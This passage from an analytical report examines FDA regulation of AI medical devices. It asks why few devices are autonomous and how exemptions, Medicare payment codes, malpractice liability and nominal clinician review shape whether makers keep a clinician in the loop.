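The FDA's public list of AI devices doesn't record whether anyone reviews the devices' output. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analyses all 1,614 entries up to June 2026 by regulatory route and specialty, but not by autonomy. Only 10 came through the ophthalmic panel. The eight FDA decisions on autonomous retinal screening up to July 2026 equal about 0.5% of the 1,614 entries. This is a minimum for autonomous devices as a whole, because there are other kinds, such as systems that adjust insulin.

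An older count shows how much the number of autonomous devices depends on the definition of autonomy. Researchers examined 49 machine-learning devices for clinicians that the FDA had authorised by February 2020, and put 14 in their most autonomous group. Most of these were triage programs like ContaCT, where a radiologist still read every scan.

The authorised descriptions of 23 of the 49 devices made the clinician responsible for the final decision or limited reliance on the software. All 49 analysed images or signals, so none could have qualified for the exemption, and the makers of those 23 must have had other reasons to keep a clinician involved. These could include the evidence the FDA would have wanted for an autonomous version.

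Autonomy also seems rare among products still in trials. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 8,532 registered AI studies and found 184, or 2.2%, in which the AI operated in a closed loop or adapted as it went. A stricter label in the same data applied to only six, a difference the paper attributes to inconsistent labelling. If the FDA were simply refusing autonomous products at the end of the process, more should appear in trials, although developers who expect a difficult review may never start a trial.

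### What makers and their advisers say

Lawyers advise companies to design for the exemption. In *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the law firm Katten advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to align their software's functions with the FDA's clarifications and, above all, to invest in labelling and an interface that support independent clinical judgement. This advice concerns outputs and disclosure, and a company could follow it without changing its model.

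The consultancy Innolitics advises companies that want to avoid a De Novo request to build a "structured procedural core" and put the conversational AI around it. The product would turn free conversation into structured data, and fixed logic would make the clinical decision. Innolitics thinks UpDoc's narrow design is probably why the FDA accepted a 510(k).

That advice came after UpDoc's clearance, so it can't have shaped the product. The history Innolitics assembled suggests the split between conversation and dosing is older. The Stanford trial of a voice assistant for insulin began in March 2021, before the current wave of chatbots. A related patent, published six months before the FDA received UpDoc's submission, already described a language model for the conversation and a clinical algorithm for the dose. The designers may have been planning for the FDA all along, or may have copied the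 written dosing rules doctors already used.

Interviews with developers are scarce. In *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, the chief executive of one start-up said other start-ups had recommended "avoiding regulatory-heavy pathways as much as possible". The remark shows that founders pass on this advice, but not what they change as a result.

*Integrating single-cell transcriptomics with deep learning for glioblastoma treatment*, a review of models for brain cancer, says that knowing the exemption's four criteria also influences how researchers approach development. But it describes exempt software as not offering diagnosis or treatment, although the statute expressly allows recommendations about both. A developer who relied on that description would leave out recommendations that the law allows.

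The most specific complaint from a maker comes from Harrison.ai, which says the FDA tracks applications that companies withdraw, but not cases in which they remove findings or narrow a product's purpose in response to the agency's feedback. The company's nine US clearances cover 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain CT scans, while it says radiologists abroad have tools that detect hundreds of findings across imaging exams. This comparison is rough because one cleared use can cover several findings. It also concerns the product's scope rather than its autonomy, since radiologists review the results in either case.

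No maker of the eight products appears to have said publicly that it kept a clinician involved to avoid FDA review. A company would have little reason to say so, because a regulator could treat the statement as evidence of the product's intended use.

### What happened when device rules changed

Economists have better evidence on whether regulation affects which devices reach the market. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by Ariel Dora Stern, examined high-risk devices approved from 1977 to 2007. The sample contained 847 approvals in 249 product categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What’s the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later ones. Stern estimated that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to introduce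 the first device in a category.

The technology's novelty explained little of the delay, but review times fell once the FDA had published objective guidelines. Clear pass marks for autonomous software might therefore reduce the disadvantage of going first without reducing the evidence required.

The first company to make a new kind of AI device faces a similar problem, because later makers can reuse the classification it paid for. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants for AI devices created categories in which the FDA later granted a total of 181 clearances. But reviewing a new kind of device doesn't always take much longer. The FDA took 89 days to authorise IDx-DR, the first of its type, and 85 days to clear UpDoc, which had a predicate.

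Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied what happens when the FDA moves an established type of device to a lower risk class. Rogers compared 12 types that moved from class III to II, and 56 that moved from class II to I, with similar types that did not move at the time.

| Change after the move | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
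| New firms entering each year | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patents |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No clear change, with a possible rise in hospitalisations | Down, with 61% to 71% fewer hospitalisations |

The 600% rise is from a low base of one new firm per device type every ten years. A more informative result is that, after a move from class III to II, firms with the least experience of FDA delays increased their submissions of new devices by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. If the same applies to software, the burden of review would matter most to start-ups.

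The safety results are harder to rely on. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, points out that the FDA's adverse event database expanded to include more kinds of reports during the 1990s, around the time of many of the moves to class I. Comparisons between earlier and later years may therefore mislead. Fiedler also doubts that the results for class III devices apply to the rest of that class, because the FDAYchose unusual devices to move.

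Autonomous AI is also much newer than the devices in the study. Rogers estimates that safety improves after a move only once a device type is about 30 years old for class III, or 63 for class II. The FDA authorised the first autonomous diagnostic AI in 2018. So the study supports the view that lighter review would attract more makers, but it doesn't show that their early products would be safe. It also didn't test whether firms add a human reviewer to escape regulation.

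### Other reasons to keep or remove a clinician

Payment favours autonomy in eye screening. Medicare pays according to CPT codes, the billing codes that the American Medical Association maintains. Optos' *2026 Retinal Imaging CPT Codes and Rates* lists three codes for remote retinal screening.

| Code | Who or what reads the photographs | National Medicare rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Clinic or remote staff | $18.70 |
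| 92228 | A physician or other qualified professional | $30.39 |
| 92229 | Software, automatically | $46.76 |

A clinic receives $16.37 more when software reads the retinal photographs than when a doctor does, although it has to pay for the software. AEYE Health uses the higher rate to market its autonomous system. Payment can't easily explain why IDx designed its product to be autonomous, because the billing code for these exams, 92229, took effect in 2021, three years after the product was authorised. It could explain why other companies followed. Even with the higher payment, autonomous exams remain a tiny share of US retinopathy screening.

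Other fields may have the opposite incentive. US radiologists usually earn a fee for interpreting a scan, so a practice could lose money if software issued the report. Software also doesn't have to be autonomous to qualify for a separate payment. The AMA classes medical AI as assistive if it detects relevant data, augmentative if it analyses data for a physician to interpret, and autonomous if it reaches its own conclusions. According to AAPC's *Identify CCTA Code With AI Analysis in 2026 MPFS Proposed Rule*, Medicare proposed in 2025 to pay for "augmentative" software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries.

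Malpractice liability gives a maker a reason to keep a clinician involved even if the FDA has no objection to autonomy. A doctor who makes the final decision may bear much of the blame for a mistake. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) says that liability generally falls on the software's creator when the software decides alone. The maker of IDx-DR accepts that liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional.

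In the blood pressure example, suppose autonomy cost the company an average of $2 a case in damages and insurance. With a one-year delay, the break-even volume would rise from 500,000 to about 833,000 cases a year. Lengthening the delay to about 22 months instead would have the same effect. An outsider who saw only that the company had kept the doctor could not tell whether liability or delay was the reason.

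A company's promise to accept liability is only useful if the company can pay. Rogers found that the safety improvements after devices moved to class I were concentrated among larger firms, which have assets to lose. Smaller firms can escape large claims through bankruptcy. A hospital that buys autonomous software from a start-up might therefore want proof of insurance as well as a contract.

Many clinicians also prefer to stay involved, or at least want regulators to check the software first. When Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from repeated review, most of the more than 45 comments opposed it, AuntMinnie reports. RSNA, the radiology society, objected that entirely new products could enter use without review. The American College of Radiology wanted any exemption to require users with suitable clinical qualifications, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA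 a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*. Radiologists have an interest in keeping their work, but they also choose and use these products, so makers have reason to listen to them under any rule.

Some software has been too unreliable to work alone. Hunt and colleagues tested general-purpose models on retinal photographs from a public dataset. The best model, GPT-4o, detected 88% of patients with more than mild retinopathy but wrongly flagged 37% of those without it. The models date from 2024, so the result helps explain earlier design choices better than current ones.

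However, a doctor's involvement doesn't always solve a reliability problem. The review *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which AI classified growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. The AI alone was not meaningfully worse than doctors who used it, but overall accuracy was limited. A maker might reasonably keep a doctor involved when such a product is used, but the trial gives little reason to expect better diagnoses as a result.

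### Nominal review or better disclosure

The main objection to the exemption is that it can reward review that is only a formality. *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application* warns that tools can escape formal approval while clinicians still rely on them heavily. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes a similar weakness in European rules, which depend on the maker's stated purpose for the software rather than its actual influence.

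Suppose doctors in the blood pressure example start approving recommendations after 20 seconds instead of two minutes. Each review now costs $1, so the clinic saves $5 of the $6 that autonomy would have saved. If the company can charge for that saving, the exempt version earns $9 a case, and an autonomous version with a one-year delay never pays off. The company would then earn more by making approval quick than by proving that the software is safe without review.

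FDA review doesn't necessarily prevent nominal clinician review either. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the documents for 717 radiology devices authorised by June 2024 and found that only 56 (8%) included testing with a human in the loop. Some of the others only improve images or take measurements, so such testing may matter less for them. But for most devices, the documents give hospitals no evidence of how well radiologists catch the software's mistakes.

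The best defence of the exemption is that it gives makers a reason to explain their software. Without it, a company with a secret algorithm would gain little by publishing the algorithm's inputs, its validation results and the patient groups in which it performs badly. The maker of the depression-treatment program in the FDA's guidance, for example, could apparently gain the exemption just by disclosing more. Hospitals and researchers can then check the company's claims, even if a busy doctor never does.

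The defence is convincing about disclosure but not about safety. Experiments have found that explanations and sources don't reliably help clinicians reject wrong advice, so clinicians can still review a well-documented product carelessly. Nobody appears to have measured whether exempt products disclose more than comparable devices.

### How to identify the effect of regulation

The January 2026 guidance created a useful test of whether the rule changes product design, because the FDA began to tolerate single recommendations for some non-urgent decisions but not for urgent ones. In *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), Haynes Boone expected the change to make new kinds of output possible.

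Researchers could compare screens from before and after the change. Suppose the share of non-urgent programs that give a single answer rose from 20% to 50%, while the share of urgent programs that do so rose from 60% to 65%. Payment, liability and better models would probably affect both groups, so the extra 25-point rise among non-urgent programs would be a reasonable estimate of the rule's effect. The comparison would test whether regulation changes outputs, but not whether it keeps clinicians involved.

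Researchers could test whether the exemption keeps clinicians involved by comparing software that reads images with software that uses ordinary records. Only the record-based software can qualify for the exemption by adding a reviewer. If the exemption has this effect, a smaller share of record-based products should be autonomous than of image-reading products with similar accuracy and risk. The retinal systems fit this pattern, but they are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the payment code.

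Changes in the other incentives would also help show whether the rule affects design. If Medicare created a payment for autonomous reading in another specialty and several products soon appeared under unchanged FDA rules, payment would be the likely cause. If hospitals dropped their own sign-off requirements once a maker accepted liability, concern about liability was probably the reason for them. If a company sold the same record-based software with a mandatory reviewer in the United States and without one in Europe, that would be evidence that regulation affected the design, as long as payment and liability were similar in both places.

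Dated design documents would be the most direct evidence, especially if they showed a team adding a reviewer after legal advice without changing the model. The FDA could collect some of this information by recording when a maker narrows a product or adds a clinician approval step during the agency's review. Harrison.ai has suggested something similar for narrowing. But those records would leave out the makers most relevant to the exemption, who can sell their software without contacting the agency.
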